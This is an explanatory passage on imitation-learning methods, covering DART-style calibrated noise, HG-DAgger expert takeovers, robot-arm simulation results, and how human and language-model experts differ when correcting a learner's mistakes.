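The noise should resemble the learner's mistakes. As Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, describe it, DART measures how the learner's actions differ from the expert's along the demonstrations:

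$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}$$

This matrix determines how the noise is distributed across the controls. If a learner's steering is often wrong but its speed is nearly always right, most of the noise goes into the steering. The trainer then scales the noise to the total error expected of the finished learner, which usually takes some trial and error. Each new trial requires more demonstrations from a person who is struggling to control the machine because of the added noise.

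In Wang and Kantor's method, the expert takes over as in HG-DAgger and gives clean demonstrations, and a computer adds the noise afterwards. It shifts the recorded states by amounts that match the learner's errors, then computes a smooth path from each shifted state back to the expert's route.

In a test of this method, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target through a cluttered space. Cloning succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. Takeovers without noise raised this to 79.9% after one round and 87.3% after five, while takeovers with calibrated noise reached 82.0% and 89.3%. Calibrated noise did as well as the best of five fixed noise levels, without having to try them all. The best level also changed during training. Large amounts of noise helped in the first round, but by the fifth they made the learner worse than no noise did.

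In a more realistic simulation with camera images, takeovers alone didn't improve on the clone's 58% success rate. Most collisions happened within the first second, so the takeovers covered few of the relevant states. With the added noise, the success rate was 69% after one round and 63% after two, with standard errors above 4 points. The expert in all of these experiments was a planning program, so they don't show whether the method is easier for people.

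### How a person's failure differs from a model's

Experts, whether people or models, are most reliable near the states they would have reached themselves. A trainer can keep the learner close to those states by having the expert take over early or by ignoring the later parts of failed attempts, but in the extreme this amounts to behavior cloning. The alternative is to make the expert reliable over a wider range of states, as SPTA does.

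The two experts fail for different reasons. A driver can see that the car is on the grass and wants to get back to the road. The driver's labels are bad because the wheel doesn't respond, and they improve when the driver takes control. A language model gives the same probabilities for the next word whether or not anyone uses them. In the takeover tests, the models wrote the rest of the answer and still failed to rescue most of the bad attempts, because they treated the learner's mistakes as part of the problem.

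Retraining is a more practical remedy for language models. A model can complete the same partial text eight times in a row and practise on thousands of others, whereas a person's time is scarce and a robot often can't return to the state where it went wrong. On the other hand, a model can always write that the text so far is wrong and start again, as long as it has room, while a robot can't undo dropping a glass.

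A human expert can also warn the trainer, and HG-DAgger relies on people noticing trouble and stepping in. When the expert is a model, its drift is harder to notice because it agrees with the learner more as its advice gets worse. The model's uncertainty provides a clue, but Wang and colleagues had to know which attempts had failed before they could tell where the advice became unreliable. Their method depends on problems with known answers, as do TOPSD and SPTA. Where nobody can check the answer, a trainer can still cut every attempt short or have the expert and learner take turns, but neither tests whether the expert could still reach the right answer.
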